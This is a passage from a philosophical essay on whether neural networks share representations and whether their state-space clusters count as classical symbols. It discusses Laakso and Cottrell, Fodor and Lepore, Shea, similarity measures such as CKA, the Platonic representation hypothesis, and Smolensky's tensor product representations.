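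The second experiment used networks with 1 to 10 hidden units, with the sequential encoding and a real encoding that now had 61 wavelengths. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation was 0.934 for each encoding. The hidden layers correlated with their inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied structure already in the data.

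This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrange the same samples in the same way. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because the real and Gaussian inputs already correlated with each other at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was a really different sense, and in the second experiment the correlation between real and sequential networks was 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the likely reason.

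Accounts of the statistic also differ. The 1998 paper correlates the distances themselves. Shea says a longer article from 2000 compares rankings, using a measure of "point alienation" that runs from −1 to +1, but Townsend says the same article uses ordinary correlation. Townsend repeated all the experiments with ordinary correlation and got similar results, so the main finding does not depend on a ranking statistic.

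A high similarity score may mainly reflect the categories the networks were trained to separate. In Townsend's face-recognition networks, the correlation was 0.94 for all the activation vectors, but 0.81 for the average of each person's vectors and 0.66 for the vectors of a single person. Networks can therefore group samples in nearly the same way but be less alike in how they arrange the groups and the samples within each group.

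Two networks can also learn the same task and have a low score. The counting and difference networks for the staircase lamp give the same correct answers, yet the correlation between their hidden-layer distances is −0.89, because each groups a pair of cases that the other separates.

### Does the same geometry mean the same content?

Churchland presented Laakso and Cottrell's results as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a *semantic* space are properties, such as being hard or heavy, while those of a *neural* space are neurons or units. A method for matching states between brains of different sizes need not match what those states mean.

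They illustrate this with the concept of a rock. Suppose one person's space has only dimensions for hardness, colour and weight. Another person's space gives rocks the same position on those three dimensions but adds a fourth, for being animate, and this person thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The smaller space fits perfectly inside the larger one, but we would hesitate to say the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

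This objection doesn't quite fit Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses the distances between points in each network's whole hidden layer, although Churchland does talk of comparing shapes within a shared subspace. The comparison therefore includes any change an extra unit makes to those distances. Shea adds that the objection assumes that every unit is a semantic dimension. If clusters are the vehicles, a network with three hidden units and one with ten can both have a cluster for red samples.

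Fodor and Lepore are still right that geometry alone does not determine content. On Shea's account, renaming the tank detector's outputs changes what its clusters represent. But renaming does not change the activation vectors, so the original and renamed networks would have a correlation of exactly 1.

Geometry may not even determine which points in two networks correspond. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the sample that produced it. According to Townsend, Churchland thought such labels would usually be unnecessary because there would generally be only one way to fit the two shapes together. But in a classifier with full neural collapse, all the class averages are equally far apart. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the averages of two such networks, and all of them fit perfectly, including those that pair one network's cats with the other's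 trucks.

Calvo Garzón reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on W. V. Quine, who argued that linguists could translate an unknown word as "rabbit" or as something much stranger, and both translations would fit everything its speakers do. Calvo Garzón argues that comparing hidden states also allows both a standard and a strange interpretation, because the two can have similar internal relations.

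### Sufficient but not required

Shea restricts the test to networks that have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples and whose hidden states form clusters. For these networks, he thinks a high score is enough for shared content. His rule assigns content to a cluster based on the samples in it and on what the outputs represent. If both are the same in two networks, the rule gives no basis for assigning their clusters different contents.

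Shea denies that a high score is *required*. Suppose two networks each have a red, a yellow and a blue cluster arranged along a line. The first has red at 0, yellow at 1 and blue at 3, and the second has red at 0, blue at 1 and yellow at 3. The red–yellow, yellow–blue and red–blue distances are 1, 2 and 3 in the first network and 3, 2 and 1 in the second, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. But both networks group the samples in the same way, so by his rule their clusters have the same contents.

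This is the exact sameness between different networks that the reply about diamonds lacked. Shea also concedes a good deal to Fodor and Lepore, who asked why causal links to the world shouldn't give every concept its meaning directly if they can give the dimensions of a space their meaning. In Shea's theory, positions in state space only sort states into vehicles. The contents come from the samples and the outputs, so little is left of the idea that meaning *is* a position.

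A high score may also not be enough to show that two networks share a representation. Suppose one network places four samples at 0, 1, 9 and 10 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1. The rankings of the six distances between samples match perfectly, including the ties. But the first network has two clear clusters, while the second spaces the samples almost evenly. Shea acknowledges that the test does not measure clustering directly, so researchers have to establish separately that both networks have clusters.

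### Networks with different histories

The colour networks all learned from the same samples, whereas people learn from different experiences. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs have different beliefs about dogs, and perhaps different arrangements of ideas around "dog", though we would normally say they share the concept. Fodor and Lepore call this the problem of collateral information. Calvo Garzón objects, in his thesis and in the article *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, that Laakso and Cottrell's experiments don't address it.

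Calvo Garzón imagines two networks that learn to add pairs of numbers between 0.0 and 0.5. With one decimal place, there are 36 possible pairs. One network is trained on five of them, with sums spread across the whole range, and the other on fourteen, most with sums between 0.2 and 0.4. He predicts that even if both networks learned to add correctly, their hidden layers would be arranged differently and would correlate poorly, so the measure would count them as unlike.

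He argues for this prediction without training the networks, and it isn't obvious that he is right, since the task itself may favour one arrangement. Shea can accept either outcome, because he never required the arrangements to match.

Different training histories are also a problem for Shea, because he uses each network's own training samples to determine its contents. Suppose two networks learn to answer "dog", but all the dogs in one network's training set are poodles. The samples in that network's cluster share two properties that are relevant to the output: they are dogs and they are poodles. Shea's rule does not settle which of these the cluster represents. If we choose "poodle", the two networks have different contents although both are supposed to recognise dogs. If we choose "dog", we have chosen the more general property because of what the output means, not because of anything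 in the training samples.

### Newer measures of similarity

Neuroscientists now use *representational similarity analysis*, which is closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's method. They measure how different a system's responses to each pair of stimuli are, put these differences in a table, and compare it with another system's table. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that such a table leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare two animals, or a brain area with a layer of an artificial network.

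Machine-learning researchers more often use *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes as their standard measure. To calculate its linear form, they subtract each unit's average activation, take the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of samples, and find the cosine between the two networks' tables of dot products. The result is between 0 and 1. It is only 0.04 for the two staircase networks, so they are very different by this measure, as they are by the correlation of distances.

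The measures don't always agree, because each ignores some differences and counts others. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) points out that choosing a measure means giving priority to certain properties of a system. Fodor and Lepore's point about respects is therefore a practical problem too.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, adopt the principle that a measure should ignore any change to the representations that leaves the model's distribution of outputs the same. This principle could guide the choice of measure, and correlating distances violates it. If we rescale H1 in the difference network by a factor of ten and adjust its outgoing weight to compensate, the distances in the original network and the altered copy have a correlation of only 0.60.

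Very different networks can also get a perfect score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that representational similarity analysis can mislead researchers about mechanisms, especially with complex stimuli. Suppose every photograph of a boat shows water and every photograph of a car shows a road. One network responds only to the shape of the vehicle, and another only to the background. Both place all the boats at one point and all the cars at another, so their distances match exactly. We would discover the difference only by including a photograph like one of a boat being towed along a road.

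This matters for Shea's claim of sufficiency, because the two networks learned the same outputs from the same samples and have the same clusters. By his rule, both clusters for boats mean "boat", provided that water in the background doesn't count as relevant to being a boat. But the second network will classify a car on a beach as a boat. Whether the two share a representation then depends on whether we are asking what their states are supposed to indicate or what causes them.

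Braun (2025) proves that in two-layer linear networks, similar representations can occur without similar functions, and vice versa. For instance, two networks could have identical hidden layers but opposite output weights, or give identical answers from differently arranged hidden layers. Braun also finds that how well a network generalises does not determine its representation. Shea's argument for content starts from success on new inputs, but such success is no evidence that two networks succeed in the same way.

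### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data and type of input. To compare an image model with a language model, for example, researchers can give photographs to the first and their captions to the second, then check whether photographs that the first represents as similar have captions that the second represents as similar. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agreed more closely.

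*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains. It argues that if models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, then larger models, models trained on more kinds of task, and models that handle both images and text should match brain recordings better.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) made the evidence for convergence less clear by showing that greater width or depth alone can raise similarity scores. Width raises them because random points in a space with many more dimensions than points are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two such sets look alike. If two layers respond to 100 samples with independent random numbers, their CKA similarity score is about 0.5 when each layer has 100 units and about 0.91 when each has 1,000.

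If researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, deeper models are likely to get a higher score by chance because they offer more comparisons. Two models with 12 layers offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the samples in one model, so that they no longer correspond to those in the other, and recalculating the score each time. This shows how high the score can be without any real correspondence. For the random layers with 1,000 units, the shuffled scores would also be about 0.91, so the original score would be no evidence of a shared representation.

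*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, as measured by CKA and two other global measures. Larger models still agreed more than smaller ones on nearest-neighbour measures, which check whether each sample has the same samples close to it in both models, but they did not agree more on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are neighbours.

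*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the two groups of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. One compares the identities of neighbours and the other amounts of similarity, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The contrast therefore doesn't by itself establish that models agree locally and disagree globally.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that we can't assess the claim of convergence until its defenders specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. If we allow any linear transformation between two layers, and each layer has at least as many units as there are samples, we can usually match the samples perfectly whatever the networks have learned. If we require the distances between samples to be equal in both layers, models with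 different widths and objectives will generally not match. Two models may also agree on one set of inputs and disagree on another.

Landau and Keren object that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what fixes the content of a representation. Without one, a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a shared representation. They see Gröger and colleagues' findings as a practical sign of the problem with disjunctive contents. This interpretation goes beyond the findings, which concern how similar two networks are, not what their states represent. But the objection doesn't depend on the findings, since even two perfectly matched networks could both be responding to water instead of boats.

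### From shared neighbours to shared types

The agreement on neighbours is still relevant to Calvo Garzón's prediction. Large models with different training data can arrange their inputs in partly similar ways, so different training histories don't always produce unrelated arrangements. This is far from a direct test, because large models' data sets often overlap, and his example requires networks whose training data differ in controlled ways.

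It also suggests that some groupings are more than accidents of one network's weights, which Shea needs to be true if a syntax is to apply to several networks. But two networks can share neighbours without sharing clusters. In the example with four samples on a line, each sample has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, although only one network has a gap between two groups. A set of directions could also produce the same neighbours as a set of clusters, so this agreement does not favour either as the unit.

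Agreement between two networks also doesn't show that training created the types. Two of Kolen's untrained networks would probably agree on many neighbours, because both would group strings by their last letters. Shuffling the samples wouldn't rule this out, because the correspondence is real. Researchers would again need to compare the trained networks with untrained ones. They would also need to compare them with the inputs themselves, as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours.

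Intervening on two networks would test more directly whether they share a type. We could move the same letter from the vowel cluster to the consonant cluster in two versions of NETtalk and compare the sounds they produce. If both networks then produce suitable consonants, for many letters and in words they weren't trained on, they use the cluster in the same way, even if the distances between their other states don't match.

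## Are such types symbols in the classical sense?

In the classical theory of mind, a symbol is more than a type of state that several systems can share. So even if two versions of NETtalk use a cluster for vowels in the same way, that is not enough to make the cluster their symbol for "vowel".

Jerry Fodor gave the theory its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which treats thinking as a series of operations on sentences in an inner language. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defined classical models by two claims:

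- Mental representations have combinatorial structure. Some are atomic, and the others consist of smaller representations. What a complex one means depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together.
- Mental processes are sensitive to this structure. They apply to a representation because of its form, whatever it is about.

They illustrate the claims with two simple machines. The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. From "A & B" it writes "A". By the same rule, it writes "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", even if that expression has never appeared before. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites a node labelled "A". It also draws the first inference, but the node for "A" is only connected to the node for "A & B", not part of it.

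The labels on a network's nodes are for our benefit, and the network would run the same if we swapped them. In a classical machine, swapping symbols on the tape changes what the machine does, even when the new symbol is a synonym of the old one. Fodor and Pylyshyn also require the structure of complex symbols to be physical. If a certain physical relation joins A to B in the state for "A & B", the same relation, or one that works in the same way, must join "A & B" to C in the state for "(A & B) & C".

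The theory is less strict in other respects than people often suppose. A classical machine can carry out many operations at once, and it does not have to contain explicit statements of the rules it follows.

### Why "Mary loves John" comes with "John loves Mary"

The main argument for classical symbols is that they easily explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. Anyone who knows English and understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn find systematicity in reasoning as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of their examples is that anyone who can infer P from "P & (Q & R)" can also infer it from "P & Q". If the thought that John loves Mary has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, anyone who can think it has everything needed to think that Mary loves John.

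Shea separates systematicity from productivity, our apparent ability to think an unlimited number of thoughts. Someone with concepts of three people and four properties can think only twelve simple thoughts by combining one of each. To think an unlimited number, that person also needs a way to join whole thoughts, for example with "and". A system could have one ability without the other.

Networks can behave systematically if someone trains them to. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that one can just as well train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so any systematicity in a network is a matter of luck. Several philosophers answered that the same is true of classical machines, since a programmer can write rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. David Chalmers added that the argument would count against all networks, including those that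 implement a classical machine. Because the brain is a neural network, it would follow that human thought can't be systematic either.

These replies show that neither architecture guarantees systematicity, but they leave the classicist with less to explain. A classical machine that understands one sentence already has the parts for the other, so the classicist has to assume only that the machine's rules treat names alike. A network with two unrelated clusters for the sentences doesn't already have those parts, so the defender of clusters has to explain where the second cluster comes from.

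### How classicists sort symbols into types

A theory of symbols must also specify when two tokens are tokens of the same symbol. In a computer the designer settles this, but nobody designed the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists the individuation of symbols among the problems for Fodor's view. The problem became pressing in 1983, when Stephen Stich proposed that psychology should drop content and classify mental states by syntax alone, because such a psychology depends entirely on how we assign tokens to types.

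We could sort symbols by their physical form, as we sort letters on a page by their shape. This may work within one brain, if all its tokens of a symbol have something physical in common, but it works badly across systems. The same string of 1s and 0s can be stored as electric charge in a memory chip or as magnetisation on a disk, and it would be surprising if your brain and mine used physically identical states for "dog".

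The second option is *computational role*, on which two tokens are of the same type if the system's processes treat them alike. Susan Schneider argues that a symbol's entire role counts. But a dog breeder draws many inferences about dogs that other people don't, so by this standard her symbol for dogs differs from theirs. Murat Aydede pressed a similar objection against Fodor, who wanted different people to share concepts. Schneider accepts that people may share few symbols and bases generalisations about people on content instead. If we count only part of the role, we need a reason for choosing that part.

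Sorting symbols by *content* would let the breeder share a symbol with everyone else. But Lois Lane's two ways of thinking about one man would be a single symbol, and we could not explain why she acts on them differently. Sorting by content would also defeat the purpose of having symbols, which was to explain how a machine that responds only to form can act in ways that fit what its states mean. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that probably nobody sorts vehicles by content alone.

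So a classicist can't dismiss clusters just because two networks seldom match exactly, or because a cluster counts as a type only in relation to the rest of its network. Symbols in the head have the same problems. We have to compare clusters with symbols by what symbols do once we have sorted them into types.

### A sentence without words

Clusters resemble classical symbols in several ways. Many physical states count as one type, we can describe the type without mentioning what it means, and the network processes its tokens without regard to their meaning. A cluster can also misrepresent, as when the *y* in "yacht" is grouped with the vowels.

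Despite this last resemblance, a classical symbol for "dog" is neither true nor false until it combines with other symbols, whereas the state for "yacht" is false by itself. In this respect a cluster is like a whole sentence, except that it has no separate parts for the letter and the property.

A cluster does have parts in another sense, since it is spread over all the units of a layer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that being distributed over many units doesn't give a representation constituents, because constituents must themselves be representations. Shea denies that single hidden units represent anything, so on his account they can't be the constituents of a cluster.

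In *The Best Game in Town*, a recent defence of the classical view, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum describe six properties of a language of thought. They treat systematicity as good evidence for such a language, not as part of its definition. On their view, a format can lack some of the six properties and still count as a language of thought, but they predict that the properties tend to occur together.

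| Property | What it means | Do clusters have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | We can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact | No |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved | No |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part picks out a thing, and another says something about it | No |
| Logical operators | Symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" apply to any suitable representation | No |
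| Inferential promiscuity | Many inferences can use the representation, automatically and without natural language | Only where connections to other systems exist |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour | Yes |

Clusters clearly have only the last property. This is consistent with Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' point that even a very simple network can use an unstructured node to express the thought that John smokes. Such a node has the right content but lacks that content's structure.

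The table also suggests that finding an abstract category in a mind or a network is weak evidence for a language of thought, because the category may not have its own symbol. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect abstract content and language-like symbols to usually occur together. But NETtalk's cluster for vowels covers many letters in many words, so its content is fairly abstract, and it has almost none of the other properties.

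In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) questions whether even human thought passes this test, arguing that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit poorly with how people think. If he is right, clusters may be no worse as a model of the mind for lacking these features, but they would still not be classical symbols.

### Exactness

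A computer can ignore the exact voltages in its wires because each circuit outputs a fresh high or low voltage, so small errors don't build up. A feedforward network has no such step, so differences within a cluster can grow from layer to layer.

Attractors come closer to symbols here. In the earlier example of two units that weaken each other, the starting points (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2) both lead to exactly (1, 0), so the settled state doesn't show where the network started. McLeod, Plunkett and Rolls suggested that attractors might be a network's symbols. They also speculated that following a rule, for example while processing a sentence, could consist of passing through a series of attractors.

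This would give a network something like a sequence of words, but not a sentence with constituents. Attractors make the types exact but don't provide a way to combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a widely accepted test by the philosopher Tim van Gelder: whenever a complex representation occurs, its constituents must occur too. For example, writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John". A network that moves from an attractor for "John" to one for "loves" is no longer in the first state. Unless it keeps some record of that state, it never has a representation of the whole sentence.

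### What clusters can combine

Clusters can sometimes combine by addition. Suppose a layer has two units with activations between 0 and 1, and that three clusters have their centres at these points:

- hairy: (0.5, 0.1)
- pet: (0.2, 0.6)
- docile: (0.6, 0.3)

Adding the first two gives (0.7, 0.7). If some inputs produce activations near that point, Shea would say that the cluster there means "hairy and a pet" and has the other two as components. Adding "hairy" and "docile" gives (1.1, 0.4), which the layer can't reach because no activation exceeds 1. Even when a sum is within range, there may be no input that produces it.

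Shea proposes a way to test whether such components affect the network's behavior. Researchers would change the weights to subtract one component, such as the one for "hairy", from every state that contains it. If the component is real, the network should then treat hairy, docile pets as it used to treat docile pets that aren't hairy, and its handling of other inputs should hardly change. A successful test would show that a state's structure affects what the system does, which is part of the classical standard.

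He nevertheless denies that this makes a network partly classical, and thinks it makes no sense to call any system "partially classical". Classical symbols explain systematicity because *any* symbol of the right kind can fill a gap in an expression, while the sums a network can form depend on the size of its state space and on its weights. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, however, treat their six properties as matters of degree, so that a format can be more or less like a language. By that standard, clusters that add up are slightly more like symbols.

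The disagreement is partly about what "symbol" means, but adding vectors has a limit under any definition. A plain sum doesn't preserve the order of its vectors, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same sum. To distinguish them, a network needs some other operation, such as Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role.

A network of the kind Shea describes also can't record a new fact by connecting clusters it already has, the way someone with concepts of dogs and of barking can connect the two to learn that dogs bark. The network has to develop a new type instead. The philosopher Eric Dietrich and the psychologist Arthur Markman took this limitation as a reason to think that cognitive systems must use symbols.

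### A syntax that doesn't combine

*Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises a dilemma that Fodor and his colleagues have often put to their opponents. If a network's representations have no structure, the network can only associate one with another, and this won't explain much of thought. If they have structure, the network is just a way of building a classical machine, and we learn nothing new about the mind from it. Fodor and Lepore put a version of this to Paul Churchland, arguing that his points in state space either describe mere processing, which has nothing to do with content, or belong to a real syntax, which must be compositional.

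Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had often tried to represent structure in networks, so structure can't be what divides the two camps. Shea replies instead that clusters are part of the processing and also a syntax, because they sort the processing into items that carry content, but that a syntax doesn't require its items to combine. A network can therefore form internal representations that explain its success, and so do more than associate inputs with outputs, without having a language of thought.

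This seems right for NETtalk, whose task doesn't require combining vowels with anything, but it is less clear how much of the mind works the same way. Shea accepts that constituents best explain systematic thought, but he suspects that such thought may extend little further than our use of language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the evidence supports language-like structure in vision, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in quick, automatic judgements, where we would least expect language to matter. If they are right, clusters account for much less of the mind than Shea thinks. Defining "symbol" won't settle this dispute, which is about evidence from psychology.

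### Where new types come from

Clusters have their clearest advantage in explaining how new types arise. Fodor argued that minds, like classical computers, have to start with their basic symbols:

1. To learn a concept, one has to form a hypothesis and test it against experience.
2. To form the hypothesis, one must already be able to represent what it says.
3. Learning can therefore only build complex concepts out of concepts one already has.
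4. Most everyday concepts can't be built from simpler ones, because they have no adequate definitions.
5. So most everyday concepts are not learned, and must be innate.

The conclusion is hard to believe because it applies even to concepts such as that of a carburettor. Most critics attack the first step by describing other ways to learn a concept. In Eric Margolis's account, a person notices the obvious features of an unfamiliar kind of animal, assigns it a new mental symbol, and assumes that its members share some hidden nature. Her ideas about fur and claws help her apply the symbol to the right animals, but they are not part of the symbol's meaning.

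Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* goes further than Margolis, who still starts with things the learner can represent. Shea argues that a new representation can develop out of states that represent nothing. Before training, NETtalk's hidden units only correlate with various features of the text. Training uses these correlations to adjust the weights, which produces a cluster for vowels. The input units do represent letters, and the letters cause the cluster to become active when it should, but "vowel" is not defined as a long list of letter strings.

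We explain this change by citing errors, weights and correlations, not by showing that the new representation follows from old ones. In this sense the change is not "explicable by content". Shea thinks Fodor overlooked this possibility because of how he understood distributed representations. Fodor asked what they are distributed *over*, and allowed only two answers, neurons or other representations. Shea answers that they are distributed over units that help to explain how the representations developed and that need not represent anything themselves. In one of Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, for instance, each measurement of light was a binary number spread over eight input units. Each unit held one digit, which meant nothing on its own.

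A bump on the head might also give someone a new concept without any inference, but nobody would call that learning. Shea explains how learning differs from such cases using a theory of how babies come to recognise faces. Newborns tend to look at moving patterns of blobs arranged roughly like a face. This tendency seems to be innate, and it gives a second system many views of real faces. From these the second system picks up what distinguishes John's face from others and what stays the same when he turns his head. The baby has to see John to learn to recognise him, because the information comes from John. If a concept of John were innate and only needed triggering, it would be a strange coincidence that John himself triggered it.

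The argument about NETtalk depends on Shea's untested claim that the hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training. Kolen's random networks are a reason to check this. If training only gave a use to an existing cluster, that change would not be an inference either, so Shea's objection to Fodor could survive in part. But the example would no longer show a new type coming into existence.

### What a Fodorian can answer

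Fodor later gave up part of the argument. According to Shea, he accepted in 2008 that people can acquire concepts without testing hypotheses, and wrote that we "jump" from a stereotype to a concept by some automatic process. He still held that innate factors determine where the jump leads, and suggested that they might fix the shape of the landscape of attractors in the brain. In an earlier revision, from 1998, he had proposed that people are born with a specific disposition to acquire the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs, rather than with the concept itself.

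This answer is partly right for artificial networks, because the architecture, starting weights and training procedure limit which groupings a network can learn. But if every type that a system *could* acquire counts as innate, we learn nothing about a particular concept by calling it innate. We want to know whether the grouping existed before the system met the things it represents, and the baby plainly could not recognise John before meeting him.

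A better Fodorian reply is that clusters are not concepts. Fodor asked how we acquire items that can recur in many different thoughts, but NETtalk's cluster for vowels occurs in only one, which is about the current letter. Shea responds that the argument for innateness would apply equally to representations without constituents, so a learned representation of that kind is still a counterexample. This answers the general claim that nothing new can be learned, but it doesn't explain how anyone acquires a new symbol.

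According to Shea, Robert Rupert tentatively proposed in 2001 that clustering could be a way of "coining terms in the language of thought", so that a new region of state space would be a new word. Shea agrees that clustering can create new types, but he doesn't think they are words yet, because a cluster expresses a whole claim and doesn't combine with others as a word would.

### Turning a cluster into a symbol

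Even if a cluster isn't a symbol, another system might make one from it. Shea describes how this could begin, with the hidden layer sending its activity to a further set of units that compete so that only one stays active at a time. With suitable learning, each cluster comes to activate its own unit, which could then become associated with a spoken word or serve as an input to a system that works with symbols.

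The harder step is giving the cluster the content of a concept. A cluster that means "this is a dog" always refers to whatever is in front of the system, while a concept of dogs must apply to Fido, to the neighbour's pet, or to an animal in a story. Shea points out that theorists often miss this step because they assume that a network's states are already concepts. The system has to bind the cluster to a separate representation of a particular thing, and later processes have to treat the pair as a claim about that thing. Shea cites a proposal by the linguist James Hurford that the brain does this in vision, where one pathway deals with what an object is and another with where it is. The same cluster could therefore be a predicate in a system that does this binding and a complete claim in one that doesn't.

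In such a mixed system, clusters would supply new basic types, which a language of thought can't explain, and the symbolic part would combine them, which clusters can't do. Few people now reject mixtures outright. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues grant that the mind may contain structures like those of deep neural networks. In a commentary on their article, Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors agree that language-like representations are part of the account but deny that we can understand them independently of the other parts. Even in a mixed system, though, the clusters wouldn't be classical symbols themselves, since the symbolic part would make the symbols out of them.

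### Structured thoughts without structured vehicles

One could also do without symbols altogether, as in O'Brien and Opie's resemblance theory, where the vehicles are individual activation vectors. These vary continuously, so they are even less like symbols than Shea's clusters, but their contents can still be abstract.

Hurley (1998) argues in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism* that we shouldn't assume a vehicle shares the properties of its content. The thought that John loves Mary has a structure, but the brain state that carries it need not have a matching one, just as a thought about something heavy need not be heavy.

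Hurley imagines two people who both seem to speak and reason normally. Mycroft's brain contains structured symbols that a Martian philosopher programmed into it before abandoning him, and he does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has only a neural network without such structure, but he grew up among people who talked to him, and his network continues to adjust as he talks and acts. Hurley thinks Marlowe has the better claim to be a real thinker. His network became organised by dealing with the systematic language around him, so the structure that explains his abilities may lie partly outside his head.

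The example is persuasive about who counts as a thinker, though it helps less with systematicity. Marlowe's upbringing explains how he acquired his abilities, but not how he understands "Mary loves John" the first time he hears it, when the people who taught him are no longer involved. Something in his network must then differ according to whether John is the one who loves or the one who is loved. Hurley can stipulate in a thought experiment that the network has no syntactic structure, but if a real network passed the same test, we would have to look inside it before agreeing that it had none.

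## Do trained networks build symbolic structure anyway?

Language models are a real case of the kind Hurley imagined. They distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", although nobody programmed structured symbols into them, and researchers can examine their internals to see how they do it.

Adding word vectors together loses the order of the words. If the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give (3, 4) plus the vector for "chase". This is an example of what cognitive scientists call the *binding problem*, the problem of how a network attaches each element to its position in a structure. It arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

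A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could propose that a network has a separate direction for each pairing of a word with a position, such as one for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. The network would then need as many directions as there are pairings, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not carry over to cats as objects.

### Multiplying words by their roles

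Smolensky's tensor product representations bind words to positions by multiplication. Each element of a structure, called a *filler*, has a vector f, and each position, called a *role*, has a vector r. The code for the whole structure is

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranging the products in a matrix, with one row for each number in the filler. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it would add the same matrix to both sentences.

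| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| dogs as object | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **sum: cats chase dogs** | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| dogs as subject | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| cats as object | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **sum: dogs chase cats** | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find the subject of the first one, we multiply the entries of each row by (0.5, 0.5) and add the results. The first row gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), which is "cats". Using (0.5, −0.5) instead gives the object, (1, 3), which is "dogs". This works because multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by the role vectors in the same way gives 1 for the subject and 0 for the object. Such reading vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a third role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

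"Cats" has the same vector in both roles. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect this role-filler independence of a language of thought, and Shea's clusters lack it.

### Fitting the code to trained networks

In 1990, Smolensky raised the possibility that networks might learn such codes without being designed to. He and three co-authors have now tested this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate a network's activation vectors by

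h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W turns the matrix into a list of the right length, and can stretch or rotate the space, while b is a constant. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that lists the fillers and roles in any input.
2. Keep the network's weights fixed, and train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula comes as close as possible to the network's own activation vectors.
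3. On new inputs, put the formula's vector in place of the network's own and let the rest of the network finish the job.

The approximation accuracy is the proportion of inputs for which the whole output is still correct.

They first trained small networks to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They used four architectures: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer (the architecture of most language models), and a "bottleneck" transformer that must encode the whole list in one vector. They trained ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and compared five role schemes.

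The bidirectional scheme, which defines a letter's role as its position counted from both ends, did best. Its average accuracy was 0.973 for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists and above 0.99 in the other 11 settings. A scheme that gave every letter the same role did badly in every setting, as expected if the networks store order. The number of roles doesn't explain the difference, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 possible roles, against 21 for the bidirectional scheme, and did worse.

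McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't require remembering their original order. The scheme with only one role worked reasonably well for this task, although most of the architectures still kept some information about order. This suggests that the code depends at least partly on the task.

### Full stops in seven language models

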